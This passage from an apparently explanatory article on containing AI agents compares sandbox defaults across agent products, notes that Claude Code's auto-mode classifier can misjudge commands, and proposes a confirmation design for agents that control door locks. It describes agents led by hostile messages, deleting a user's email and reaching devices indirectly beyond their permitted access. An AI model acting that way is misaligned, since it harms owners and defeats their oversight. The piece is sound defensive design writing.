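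| OpenClaw | A separate container for each session's tool calls | No |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | A container on GitHub's machines, with a firewall and read-only access | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's machines, with one repository and one branch at a time | Yes |

The difference makes some sense, because GitHub controls the machines its agents run on and can prepare them in advance, while a program on someone's laptop has to work with whatever is already there. A strict default would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work. But a setting people have to find and turn on mostly protects those who already know about the risk. McKerchar advises using a cloud service where possible, since it keeps the agent away from the user's own files with less effort.

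Whether a sandbox is on by default also affects other protections. For instance, OpenClaw withholds its scheduling tool from agents in a sandbox, so an owner who never turns the sandbox on doesn't get that protection either.

Claude Code's auto mode works well with a sandbox but doesn't replace one. Its classifier sometimes misclassifies a command, whereas the kernel applies the sandbox's limits the same way every time. The sandbox can block access to a folder, but it doesn't check whether the user wanted the agent to delete a file it's allowed to edit.

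OpenClaw's own documentation, which McKerchar quotes, describes its sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary". A sandbox also cannot prevent an agent from misusing access that it needs for its job. If Summer Yue's agent had run in a container with permission to manage her mailbox, it could still have deleted her email.

### Door locks and other devices

The same reasoning applies to agents that control physical devices. For example, a household agent might be able to read its owner's messages, tell from sensors when the house is empty, and unlock the front door. Such an agent has all three properties in the Rule of Two. A list of allowed network addresses wouldn't help, because the command to unlock the door would go to an address on the list. Locking the door again wouldn't bring back anything a burglar had taken.

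The household could borrow GitHub's separation of proposals from changes. The agent would have no credentials for the lock. A small program would hold them and accept two requests, "lock" and "unlock". It would lock the door immediately, but wait to unlock it until someone entered a code on a keypad or confirmed the request on their phone. Each confirmation would unlock the door once, and the program would lock it again after 30 seconds. A hostile message could then produce an unwanted request on the owner's phone, but couldn't unlock the door by itself.

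An agent that could only lock the door would still break the Rule of Two under a strict reading, since locking a door changes something in the outside world, but it would be far less dangerous. The remaining risk is that it locks someone out, or traps someone inside during a fire, so the door should open by hand from the inside, whatever the software does.

Permission to use one device can also give an agent indirect control of another. If a separate home automation opens the windows whenever the living room gets too hot, an agent that can turn on the heater can open the windows too, even if it has no access to them. The developer should check what each command can set off before allowing it, and set the maximum temperature in the thermostat, where the agent can't change it.
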